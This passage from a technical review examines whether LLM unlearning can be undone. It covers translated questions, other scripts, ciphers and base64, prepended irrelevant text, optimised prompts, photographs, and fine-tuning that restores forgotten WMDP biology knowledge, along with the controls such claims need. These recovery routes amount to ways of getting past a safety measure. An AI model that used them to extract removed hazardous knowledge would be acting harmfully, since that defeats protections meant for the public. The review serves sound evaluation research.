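The first control for false forgetting is to check that the original model could give the fact by the same route. Skow and colleagues count a language as usable if teaching raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.05, to at least 0.10. On average, only 54% of cases met this standard when the question and answer were both in a language other than the one used for teaching. In Llama, 30% did. In the remaining cases, a wrong answer after unlearning is little evidence that the model forgot the fact.

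The retain-only model also has to be tested through the same route, as Farashah and colleagues did in all ten of their languages. In Farsi, for example, the retain-only model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.10, compared with 0.91 for the model before unlearning.

These two references don't rule out damage. Skow and colleagues gave some languages more weight during unlearning, which in Llama lowered the share of answers that fully revealed a fact from 32% to 26%. It also raised the share of gibberish from 6% to 18%, which is more than enough to account for the improvement. Researchers can detect such damage by asking, in the same language, about facts the model should have kept, and by recording how many answers are unreadable.

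Comparing methods also requires a rule that stops each run at the same amount of forgetting, such as the one Skow and colleagues use. For each language used in unlearning, they track progress, the share of the original gap that a checkpoint has closed (the same as $1 - R$). They take the first checkpoint where progress averages at least 0.95 and no language is below 0.90. A model with progress of 0.99 in English, 0.97 in Arabic and 0.89 in Chinese would meet the average but would have to continue because Chinese is below 0.90.

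This rule makes the comparison fairer, but it matches methods on only one measure of forgetting, and another measure can give a different result. After Farashah and colleagues used gradient difference with a KL penalty in English, the probability of the correct English answers fell to 0.00, below the retain-only model's 0.09. But the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a reworded correct one, was 0.52, much closer to its value before unlearning (0.48) than to the retain-only model's (0.67). The model may have unlearned one wording of each answer more thoroughly than the fact itself, or the training may have distorted all the probabilities too much for the ratio to be meaningful.

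An unlearning method that suppresses facts too strongly can also reveal which facts it targeted. Shao and colleagues tried to distinguish forgotten facts from facts the model had never seen, using the probability the model assigned to each. A score of 0.5 means chance, and their retain-only model scored 0.46. After NPO, the score fell to 0.20 because the model assigned the forgotten facts even lower probabilities than unfamiliar ones. Someone who expected this could reverse the test and identify the forgotten facts with a score of 0.80. This wouldn't give anyone answers they didn't already have, but it would confirm that the model had once been trained on them.

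### Tests that supply part of the answer

The opposite error is to find leakage where there is none, because the model learned something from the test itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other TOFU authors it had never encountered. The questions were multiple-choice, but any attack that fine-tunes an unlearned model on related facts could have the same problem, since part of the knowledge it seems to recover may be new.

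An attacker's prompt can also carry information. Feng and colleagues estimate that in one attack, which puts 100 optimised tokens in front of every WMDP biology question, the tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. That is slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode the answers the attack seemed to recover. To show that this can happen, they optimised such a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had never memorised the test, so the improvement must have come from the prompt, which supplied either answers or general help with this kind of question.

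A plain translation adds far less information, but it can still add some. For example, Russian verbs in the past tense show whether their subject is male or female, so a translated question about an author could reveal the author's gender. Asking a retain-only model the same translated question would show how much this helps.

### Whether forcing the answer language reveals more

Two studies got opposite results from telling a model which language to answer in. When Xiang and colleagues told models to answer in the language in which the models had learned the facts, scores rose by 5 to 61 points across all 20 language pairs. Shao and colleagues told unlearned models to answer in a different language from the question, and average overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.0658 to 0.0237. They conclude that asking and answering in the same language is the stricter test.

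Differences in how the studies taught the facts could explain their opposite results. Xiang and colleagues taught each model the facts in one language. A model that had learned them in English could rarely answer a German question in German, so the instruction let it answer in the language it had been trained to use for those facts. Shao and colleagues taught their model in ten languages, always with the question and answer in the same language. Their instruction therefore made the model switch languages, which it had not been trained to do. Scores also fell for the facts the model was supposed to keep, which suggests that the switch itself was difficult.

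But teaching isn't the only difference. Xiang and colleagues measured their gains before any unlearning, and Shao and colleagues measured afterwards. Skow and colleagues' models let us check the idea after unlearning, because each had learned the facts in one language. On questions in other languages, teaching had raised the probability of answers in the taught language by 0.47 and of answers in the question's language by 0.09. SimNPO left about 9% and 18% of these gains, respectively. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of 0.04 and 0.02 in leftover probability, so answers in the taught language still leaked more. The same calculation for RMU gives 0.04 and 0.03.

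Shao and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both 0.0658 and 0.0237 are far below the 0.21 that their retain-only model scored when it answered in the language of the question, so the drop can't show that the model revealed less knowledge. Word overlap could also have missed correct answers if the model ignored the instruction and replied in the language of the question. A few language pairs, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, scored much higher than the average and would be worth checking individually.

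A developer usually doesn't know which languages a model learned a fact in, so it makes sense to test both ways. To settle the dispute, researchers could teach copies of the same model a set of facts in either one language or ten, then test both kinds of answer before and after unlearning. They would compare each copy with a model trained only on the retained data.

### The controls that a claim of leakage needs

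A claim that a fact leaked through some language is credible if the researchers have done at least the following:

1. They put the same question, by the same route, to the model before unlearning, the unlearned model and a retain-only model. The unlearned model has to give the fact clearly more often than the retain-only model.
2. They judged the meaning of each answer in whatever language it came, and had people who know the language check a sample.
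3. They used enough separate facts to rule out luck, and counted how many survived in at least one language as well as the average for each language.

To claim that a fact is gone in some language, researchers also have to show that the original model could state it in that language and that the unlearned model can still state similar facts it was meant to keep. To claim that one method leaks less than another, they have to stop both methods at the same amount of forgetting in the languages used for unlearning.

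Training a retain-only model is usually too expensive when the facts come from pretraining. The best substitute is probably to choose questions with a rate of correct guesses known in advance, as Deeb and Roger did with the dates of events, and to check that rate separately in each language.

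## Whether other scripts, ciphers, base64 and code bring a forgotten fact back

Hindi speakers often write their language in Latin letters as well as the native script, so a model can be asked the same question in either script without changing the words or grammar. Skow and colleagues used this to test the effect of script alone. They had models unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, kept the answers in native script, and then asked the questions in both scripts. For a question about the genre of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in native script.

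The drop depended on the form of the question. The correct answer was the same string of characters for both forms, so unlearning can't simply have made those words less likely everywhere. The model had presumably learned the fact in native script, the only script the benchmark uses for Hindi. If so, it had no separate record in Latin letters to erase, and unlearning only blocked one way of reaching the fact.

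Averages over 318 facts show the same pattern. In 16 runs with two model families, unlearning lowered the answer's probability much more when the test questions were in the same script as the unlearning questions. The extra drop was a factor of about 420 with SimNPO and 3,900 with RMU, converted from the log units that Skow and colleagues report. These factors may overstate the practical difference, because every run lasted 100 updates and some may have kept lowering the probability of answers that were already forgotten. They also don't show how accessible the facts remained in the other script.

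Script seemed to matter little when the same researchers compared sets of languages. The two findings are compatible because English and Turkish share an alphabet but few words, so a block tied to particular tokens would miss most Turkish questions despite the shared alphabet.

### Encoded questions as routes

Encodings change how a question looks even more. Base64 rewrites the bytes of a text using 64 characters, mostly letters and digits. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, and the best-known one, ROT13, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A question can also be written as code, such as a data record with one field left empty.

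If Kotha and colleagues are right, questions written in other scripts, ciphers, base64 or code could get around unlearning because they look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Under Wu and colleagues' semantic hub hypothesis, code can also reach some of the same internal concepts as ordinary text.

Some evidence also suggests that unlearning depends on particular tokens. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning works by shifting a model's focus away from certain key tokens in the prompt. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a side effect in which tokens from the forget set trigger bad answers even to harmless questions. An encoded question contains few or none of those tokens, but if the model decodes it by writing it out in plain text, the tokens return to its context and unlearning may work as usual. Encoded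 questions should therefore recover more knowledge when the model decodes them without writing them out, which is harder.

Encodings can also get around refusal training, but that is a different mechanism, because refusal training doesn't try to remove the knowledge.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

To answer an encoded question, a model has to decode it, retrieve the fact and sometimes encode the answer. Let $d$ be the chance that it decodes the question correctly, $k$ the chance that it gives the right answer once it has the question, and $e$ the chance that it encodes the answer correctly ($e = 1$ if the answer can be in plain text). If it fails at decoding or encoding, it may still be right by luck, with probability $g$. Treating the steps as independent, the chance of a correct answer is:

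$$p = d\,e\,k + (1 - d\,e)\,g$$

Suppose an untouched model gives a fact 95% of the time when asked plainly but decodes only 30% of encoded questions. Ignoring lucky guesses, it will answer about 28% of them correctly. If it also has to encode its answers and succeeds half the time, the figure drops to 14%. An unlearned model that scored 14% would seem to have forgotten nearly everything, but it might have forgotten nothing.

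Even a score of zero can be misleading when the forget set is small. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about two authors. A model that decodes 5% of questions and retains every answer as well as in the example has about a one in seven chance of getting none of the 40 right.

The control is to put the same encoded questions to the model before unlearning and to a retain-only model, then compute residual access on that route. If $d$, $e$ and $g$ are the same in all three models, they cancel:

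$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}} = \frac{d\,e\,(k_{\text{U}} - k_{\text{O}})}{d\,e\,(k_{\text{FT}} - k_{\text{O}})} = \frac{k_{\text{U}} - k_{\text{O}}}{k_{\text{FT}} - k_{\text{O}}}$$

Unlearning might also damage a model's ability to decode, so researchers should ask encoded questions about facts the model was meant to keep. If the original model can barely use the encoding, the test is inconclusive because its baseline score is close to zero.

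Researchers should also measure how accurately models decode the test questions themselves, because models make more mistakes on unlikely text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded a ROT13 sentence but changed the unusual name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". It also failed on a message with each letter shifted two places, a cipher about 60 times rarer than ROT13 in internet text. Current models are probably much better at this, but a small model that made the same kind of mistake on a TOFU question would answer about the wrong author.

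Unlearning researchers mostly use small models, which may be unable to decode ciphers at all. In one test using a cipher that shifts each letter 12 places, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o got at most 36% of the texts exactly right, while the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 got none right.

Writing in a cipher can be difficult even for large models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports prompting Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to reason in ROT13. None of the four wrote it legibly, even when asked something as simple as the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could.

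### The few tests that come close

There is very little direct evidence. No published study appears to have tested an unlearned model with base64 or cipher questions under these controls, and even recent test suites leave encodings out. *Cascade* (2026) collects 4,400 answers from each model to five kinds of question about TOFU's authors, none of them encoded. Gupta and colleagues used eight kinds of adversarial prompt, including role play, false authority and multiple choice, but no encodings. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) includes a test called "obfuscation", but it only rewrites the question as a hypothetical scenario.

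Research on code models mostly studies how to make a model forget code itself, rather than whether code can bring back a forgotten fact. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), the model has to forget code that, for example, users have reported for copyright infringement.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) comes closer. Its researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that call for those algorithms. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with fairly easy test problems, but no model recovered any of the six with the hardest. This pattern suggests that the models worked out the easy algorithms again, and doesn't show that they still remembered them. With hints, one unlearned model did better than the original on two algorithms. Facts such as an author's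 birthday would make a better test of code as a route, because a model can't work them out.

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) came closest to testing encoded answers. They asked models plain-English questions about 200 famous people and had them spell out the answers one character at a time. A model that has learned not to produce the token "1947" might still produce its digits separately.

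The table shows how much unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of its value before unlearning. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse. ROCR, Ye and colleagues' method, edits one layer so that the model treats a name as if it belonged to someone else.

| Model and method | Facts to forget, ordinary answer | Facts to forget, spelled out | Facts to keep, spelled out |
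|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 46.8 | 17.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3, rejection tuning | 58.1 | 19.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 48.9 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, ROCR | 71.5 | 28.7 | 1.8 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 54.8 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, NPO | 53.1 | 79.5 | 71.6 |

In Llama 3, every method had much less effect on spelled-out answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and NPO mainly make particular tokens less likely and leave much of the knowledge in place.

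The ROCR results make this less certain. ROCR changes how the model recognises the person, so it should work about equally well however the model writes the answer. Yet its effect was 2.5 times larger on ordinary answers than on spelled-out ones, close to the ratios for gradient ascent (2.9) and NPO (2.7). The spelling test may therefore be less sensitive to lost knowledge, whichever unlearning method is used. Only a model that never learned the facts would show how low the spelled-out scores can go.

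In Mistral, gradient ascent and NPO seem to have worked even better on spelled-out answers than on ordinary ones. But the last column shows that they did nearly as much damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep. Mistral was also poor at spelling out answers before unlearning, giving them a probability of only 27%, compared with 64% for ordinary ones.

### Rephrased questions and the format of the answer

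There is more evidence on questions that stay readable. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried rewriting questions as poems, removing technical terms, translating them, and putting five solved questions from another subject before them. They tested RMU and LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent. After LLMU, Llama 3 8B answered only 3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, but 37% when they were translated into Hindi.

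A score of 3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was mostly not choosing an option. The published figures imply that it chose one for about 5% of the English questions and 77% of the Hindi ones. When it did choose, it was less accurate in Hindi (49%) than in English (59%), so the translation mainly got the model to answer. An accuracy of 49% is still well above chance, so some knowledge survived, but much less than the twelvefold increase suggests. For Zephyr after RMU, translating the questions into Hindi raised accuracy from 15% to 29%, which is barely above chance.

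In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology questions. To separate knowledge from answer format, they scored each model both by the answer it wrote and by which of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. The second score works even when the model writes nonsense. The table shows the second score, in per cent, for two versions of Zephyr, one unlearned with RMU and the other with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Zephyr scored 66.5% before unlearning.

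| Change to the question | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Irrelevant English text in front | 32.3 | 39.8 |
| Irrelevant Latin text in front | 33.4 | 40.0 |
| Irrelevant Hindi text in front | 30.7 | 57.1 |
| Translated into French | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| Translated into German | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Translated into Hindi | 28.0 to 30.1 | 29.3 |

Adding irrelevant Hindi text to the questions raised the accuracy of written answers from Zephyr unlearned with ELM to 57.3%, which restores over three-quarters of the original model's margin over guessing. (One table lists the accuracy before the text was added as 18%, but the other figures in the same row imply 29%.) The added text contained nothing about biology and was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. The questions stayed in English, so the model had nothing to decode. This is strong evidence that the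 knowledge was still in the weights. Three other models unlearned with ELM showed the same effect, reaching 47% to 59%.

Translating the questions into Hindi did not have this effect. The Hindi text in front of the questions may have worked because of its length, since these models probably split Hindi into many more tokens than English. Jang and colleagues leave the cause to future work but mention tokenisation as a possibility. Replacing the Hindi text with irrelevant English text of the same number of tokens would be a good way to check whether length explains the effect.

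After RMU, Zephyr chose one of the four letters in only 37% of its answers. In the rest, the letter with the highest probability was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the badly formatted replies weren't hiding correct answers. Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. If a model often fails to pick a letter, any prompt that gets it to pick one will raise its score towards 25%, even if it has no knowledge left.

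### Why RMU resists these changes but leaks across languages

None of these prompts raised the accuracy of models unlearned with RMU much above chance. But in Skow and colleagues' survey, when both the question and the answer changed language, RMU left more of the forgotten knowledge accessible than the other methods did, at 36% of the original gap.

The two tests compare different routes, though. A WMDP answer is a letter, which is the same in every language, so translation changes only the language of the question. When only the question's language changed, Skow and colleagues found that RMU left just 9%.

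Scores on translated questions also need the control described for ciphers. Suppose untouched Zephyr scored 35% on the Hindi questions, 10 points above guessing. If RMU left 36% of that margin, the unlearned model would score 28.6%, which is within the range Jang and colleagues measured. Their results would be consistent even with the larger leak. Such a low starting score is less plausible for French and German, which Zephyr probably handles better.

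Multiple-choice tests can miss knowledge too. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation. A probability score can pick up traces of knowledge too small to change the model's top choice. But multiple choice doesn't always make unlearning look more effective. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, rejection tuning or DPO lowered the probability of the correct option by only 4% to 20%, a smaller drop than for ordinary answers.

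The facts also differ, since WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining while TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, but this alone would suggest that RMU leaks more on WMDP, because pretrained facts seem harder to remove. RMU's training data may be a better explanation. For TOFU, RMU trains on the questions the model has to forget, in one language, while for WMDP it trains on documents that don't contain most of the answers. *SHRED* (2026) found that at most 46% of the cybersecurity questions had a correct answer that shared a keyword with those documents, and only one of the five matches it inspected was a real overlap in knowledge. To lower the scores on the other questions, RMU has to disrupt the model's knowledge of the whole subject, which is more likely to affect reworded and translated questions too.

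*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found signs of broad disruption in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The paper computes a score from a model to check whether the model recognises a piece of knowledge, even when it has learned to conceal that knowledge. After RMU, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for items the model had never known. Unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered the score for biology from 0.91 to 0.68 and for chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51.

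The paper treats this drop as erasure, but Doshi and Stickland's last experiment suggests that the knowledge can survive RMU. They took the Zephyr model that had unlearned WMDP with RMU and fine-tuned it on ordinary web text. Its accuracy on the biology questions returned to 65.7%, close to the original 66.3%. General web text is unlikely to have taught it all those answers, so most of them were probably still in the weights. None of the rewordings and translations that Jang and colleagues tried got past RMU, but they didn't try a cipher, and Zephyr may decode ciphers too poorly for such a test to be informative.

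## Whether a picture brings back a fact forgotten in text

A question about Taylor Swift's birthplace can name her, or it can show her photograph and ask where this person was born. The photograph contains none of the words a developer would use to make the model forget the answer, so it might get past an unlearning method that depends on those words. But a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, first has to recognise Swift in the photograph before it can recall anything about her.

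### How a picture reaches the language model

These models usually start with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors. The language model can't use those vectors directly, so designers add a connector between the two. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of connector, all with LLaMA-family language models.

LLaVA-1.5 uses a **projection layer**, a small two-layer network that converts the image vectors into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors alongside the question's tokens.

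InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, which has 32 learned queries that extract information from the image encoder's output. The language model receives only the 32 resulting vectors from each picture, however detailed the picture is.

IDEFICS uses **gated cross-attention** instead of putting the image among the tokens. Extra layers spaced throughout the language model use each text vector to select information from the image and add it to that vector. A learned gate controls how much they add.

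For the projection design, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, write the model's output as:

$$X_O = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{V}(X_I));\, X_Q\big)$$

Here $X_I$ is the image, $X_Q$ is the question, $\mathcal{V}$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{W}$ is the projection layer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model. A text-only question never passes through $\mathcal{V}$ or $\mathcal{W}$, so unlearning with text-only questions can't change either. The model will probably still turn a photograph of Swift into something its language model recognises.

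Whether the model then recalls her birthplace depends on what the unlearning changed. If her name and her face lead to the same internal concept, as the semantic hub hypothesis suggests, changing what the model recalls from that concept should affect recall from both. If the unlearning only blocks recall when the tokens of her name appear, the photograph could still bring the birthplace back.

### Early benchmarks with invented people and real images

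Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, invented 500 people, each with a computer-generated portrait and 14 questions, seven asked with the portrait and seven in text alone. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B on these profiles, then had the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the profiles. They also changed the pose and angle of the portraits to test whether forgetting extended beyond the exact images used in training.

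Which training data worked better for unlearning seemed to depend on the test. Text alone worked better when the model had to write out private details or fill in a blank, while text and portraits together worked better on multiple-choice questions that came with a picture.

UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark from *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), has 500 examples that human evaluators checked. Each has an image, a question and its answer, plus altered versions of the image and question. The benchmark also includes related images and questions, meant to show whether deleting one piece of information damages others. In its tests, a defender deletes a single piece of information and attackers try to recover it, some with access to the model's internal workings.

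CLEAR, another benchmark from 2024, adds faces to TOFU's invented authors. Using invented people lets researchers control what information about them the model is trained on, but the comparison of real and invented faces described earlier suggests that invented people may be too easy to forget.

### Forgetting real facts by name or by photograph

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UNLINK-VL from facts that models already knew. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that both Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision could recognise by name and from each of two images. They used one image for unlearning and kept the other for testing. The benchmark has about 11,900 questions, each in two versions, one that names the subject and one that shows its image instead.

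The original models could recognise every subject in the test images, which is an important control. The design also varies the format of the unlearning data separately from the format of the test. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks either relied on invented profiles or didn't vary the two formats separately.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen3-VL-8B lost when unlearning could change all of its weights. The first figure is the loss on the facts to forget, and the figure in brackets is the loss on facts about other subjects. Before unlearning, the model answered 85.1% of the text questions and 82.6% of the picture questions correctly. Refusal training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know.

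| Method | Unlearned with text, asked in text | Unlearned with text, asked with a picture | Unlearned with pictures, asked with a picture | Unlearned with pictures, asked in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 (19.1) | 8.4 (17.0) | 30.2 (19.3) | 18.3 (17.3) |
| DPO | 26.2 (10.7) | 6.8 (7.9) | 26.6 (10.0) | 16.7 (8.5) |
| NPO | 35.3 (14.9) | 11.6 (11.9) | 37.4 (14.7) | 22.2 (12.5) |
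| Refusal training | 32.2 (12.2) | 10.0 (9.1) | 33.8 (10.9) | 20.8 (9.9) |

Text-only unlearning carried over poorly to pictures. After adjustment for different starting scores, scores on picture questions fell only 27% to 34% as much as scores on text questions. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to text, where scores fell 58% to 61% as much as on picture questions.

The figures in brackets show that text-only unlearning lowered accuracy on picture questions about as much for the subjects the model was meant to keep as for those it was meant to forget. With gradient ascent, the drop was twice as large for the subjects it was meant to keep. The small drop on the targets could therefore be entirely general damage, rather than forgetting that carried over from text. Unlearning with pictures was more selective. With DPO, NPO and refusal training, accuracy on text questions fell 8 to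 11 points more for the targets than for other subjects.

Showing the photograph also recovered much more than rewording the question. After text-only unlearning with NPO, the model answered 49.8% of the original text questions, 55.6% of the reworded ones and 71.0% of the picture questions. In one example, a model that had unlearned with DPO replied in text that it didn't know Swift's birthplace, then correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her picture. The asymmetry also appeared with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

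None of these methods came close to complete forgetting, though. Even the best left the model answering about half of the questions in the format used for unlearning. Nobody knows how a model that had never learned these facts would score. A picture can help a model guess, for instance when a landmark's architecture suggests a country, and a name can help too.

The asymmetry may arise because text-only unlearning can depend on the tokens of a name, which a photograph doesn't contain. Unlearning with pictures can't depend on a name, so it may have to act later in the model, nearer to the concept that name and face share. To test this, researchers could ask about the same people in text without naming them, for example by describing their best-known work. If the fact comes back this way too, the weakness is a narrow update, like the ROME edits that failed even in English, and pictures are just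 one of many ways around it.

### What a model learns from faces and descriptions

Knowledge also seems to move more easily from pictures to text than from text to pictures when a model is learning. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and made 100 training portraits and 100 written descriptions of each person's appearance. They taught Gemma-3-4B to name each person from either the portraits or the descriptions, then tested it with a new portrait and a new description.

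In runs that also taught each person's favourite number, models trained on descriptions named everyone from a new description but only 35% or 36% of people from a portrait, while those trained on portraits named everyone from a new portrait and 62% to 68% of people from a description. Larger models did better in both formats, but the proportion that carried over from one format to the other hardly changed. Training on generated pairs of similar portraits and captions helped, but training on pairs of unrelated images and captions didn't.

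Even before any unlearning, a model can recognise someone in a picture and know a fact about them, yet fail to recall that fact from the picture. One model learned to name people from portraits and, separately, to give the favourite number that went with each name. It did both almost perfectly, but it gave the right number from a portrait only 65% of the time. Another model, which had learned names from descriptions, gave the right number from a description only 11% of the time.

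Wen and colleagues found gradient ascent too destructive for their unlearning test, so they trained the model to give each person a new name and measured how often it still gave the old one. When they taught the new names in the same format as the old ones, either portraits or descriptions, accuracy on the old names fell by a similar proportion in both formats. When a model had learned the old names from portraits and they taught it the new ones with descriptions, its accuracy fell on descriptions but barely changed on portraits. Teaching new names with portraits to a model that had learned from descriptions also affected its accuracy less on descriptions than on portraits. Xiang and colleagues saw something similar with languages, where unlearning in Chinese had little effect on a model that had learned its facts in English.

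This doesn't explain the results from UNLINK-VL. Models presumably learn birthplaces mostly from text, so text-only unlearning should have spread evenly to pictures, but it didn't. However, Wen and colleagues changed the link between an appearance and a name, while UNLINK-VL targets the link between a person the model already recognises and a fact about them. Replacing an old name with a new one may also have different effects from making an answer less likely.

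### Why harmful behaviour spread the other way

Balaji and colleagues found the opposite, that text-only unlearning carried over to pictures better than the reverse. They trained LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS to stop complying with harmful requests, using gradient ascent on harmful replies, ordinary training on a refusal, and a penalty against changing other behaviour. After text-only unlearning, all three models refused more than 95% of harmful requests in pictures.

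To test the other direction, Balaji and colleagues trained the models on harmful requests that came with images, then asked 72 text-only questions. The table shows the percentage of replies that weren't refusals and the percentage that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. CrossInf is their method.

| Model | Not refused, before | Not refused, ordinary unlearning | Not refused, CrossInf | Flagged, before | Flagged, ordinary unlearning | Flagged, CrossInf |
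|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 100.0 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

These results contradict UNLINK-VL less directly than they seem to. Refusing is a general behaviour, whereas forgetting a birthplace means changing one particular answer. Farashah and colleagues similarly found that unlearning stereotypes spread much further between languages than unlearning facts did. The test pictures also contained written requests, so the models had to read words rather than recognise a person or place. Some of the 72 text questions asked for academic explanations, which a model could reasonably answer.

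Balaji and colleagues think the three models differ because they connect pictures to text in different ways. They suggest that the Q-Former's narrow channel links pictures and text closely, so unlearning spreads easily between them, while LLaVA's projection lets the language model handle them separately. But they tested only one model of each design, so differences in the encoders and training data could also be responsible.

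They also tried changing one component at a time. Changing only the vision encoder or only the connecting part had no effect on answers to text-only questions, as expected, because those questions use neither part.

CrossInf tries to improve the spread by training only the parts of the language model that matter most in both formats. It divides the model into blocks, each a single weight matrix in a single layer. For each block $b$, it measures how strongly the training examples call for a change there, and does the same for a small set of examples in the other format:

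$$\text{IF}_b = -\,G_{\text{cross}}\,C^{-1}\,G_f^\top, \qquad S_b = \sum_{i,j}\big|\text{IF}_b[i,j]\big|$$

The rows of $G_f$ hold the sizes of the gradients, the changes that training would make, on the unlearning examples. $G_{\text{cross}}$ holds the same for the examples in the other format, and $C$ corrects for the typical size and spread of the unlearning gradients. CrossInf then applies the ordinary unlearning loss to the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the rest. Updating 50% of the blocks worked best for LLaVA, and 30% worked best for the other two models.

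Because the score uses only the sizes of the gradients, it can't show whether the text and picture gradients would change a block in the same way or in opposite ways. Training an equal number of randomly chosen blocks would be a useful comparison, since updating fewer weights may help whichever ones they are. CrossInf also uses some data in the second format, although it never trains on those examples.

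By the classifier's count, CrossInf more than halved the remaining gap in InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, the two models whose designs connect text and pictures closely. But the counts are small. On 72 questions, flagged replies fell from two to none in InstructBLIP and from seven to none in IDEFICS. They fell from ten to one in LLaVA, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument that LLaVA's looser design limits what changes to the language model can achieve.

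The refusal figures hardly improved, and got slightly worse in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute LLaVA's figure to broken replies that are neither refusals nor harmful. That may be right, but their human annotators found that the classifier missed 49% of unsafe replies overall and 74% of those from unlearned models. Unsafe replies may therefore have remained even where the classifier gave a score of zero.

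A further test used 90 pictures of written requests in a wider range of styles. After text-only unlearning, the models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of the requests, although the classifier flagged only 16% to 39% of the replies. CrossInf again reduced the flagged replies to zero, but its effect on refusals depended heavily on how many blocks it trained. InstructBLIP failed to refuse 14% of the requests when CrossInf trained 10% of the blocks, but 64% when it trained 30%, the share used in the main results.

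Measurements inside the models fit suppression better than removal. The vectors stayed nearly unchanged through the early and middle layers and changed mainly in the last ones. After text-only unlearning, the share of picture requests that LLaVA didn't refuse fell from 86% to 1%, but its representations of harmful pictures hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to refuse without processing the pictures much differently, which fits the first explanation.

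### When the model is supposed to keep the fact

Some researchers want unlearning to affect only one format. Huo and colleagues designed MMUnlearner to make a model stop recognising a person in an image while still understanding the rest of the image and answering text-only questions about that person.

MMUnlearner therefore restricts which weights unlearning can change. It compares how sensitive each weight is to picture questions about the targets, $T$, with how sensitive it is to everything the model should preserve, $P$, including text questions about the same targets:

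$$m = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{(\nabla \mathcal{L}^T)^2}{(\nabla \mathcal{L}^P)^2} \ge \beta\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^T$ and $\mathcal{L}^P$ are the losses on the two kinds of data. The forgetting part of the loss can change a weight only if its $m = 1$. Huo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so a weight gets $m = 1$ only if it matters at least as much for the target as for the preserved data.

The table shows accuracy on people to forget from MLLMU-Bench, in per cent. All the unlearning used picture questions.

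| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, picture questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text questions | Qwen2-VL-7B, picture questions | Qwen2-VL-7B, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 38.4 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 33.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.0 | 54.4 |

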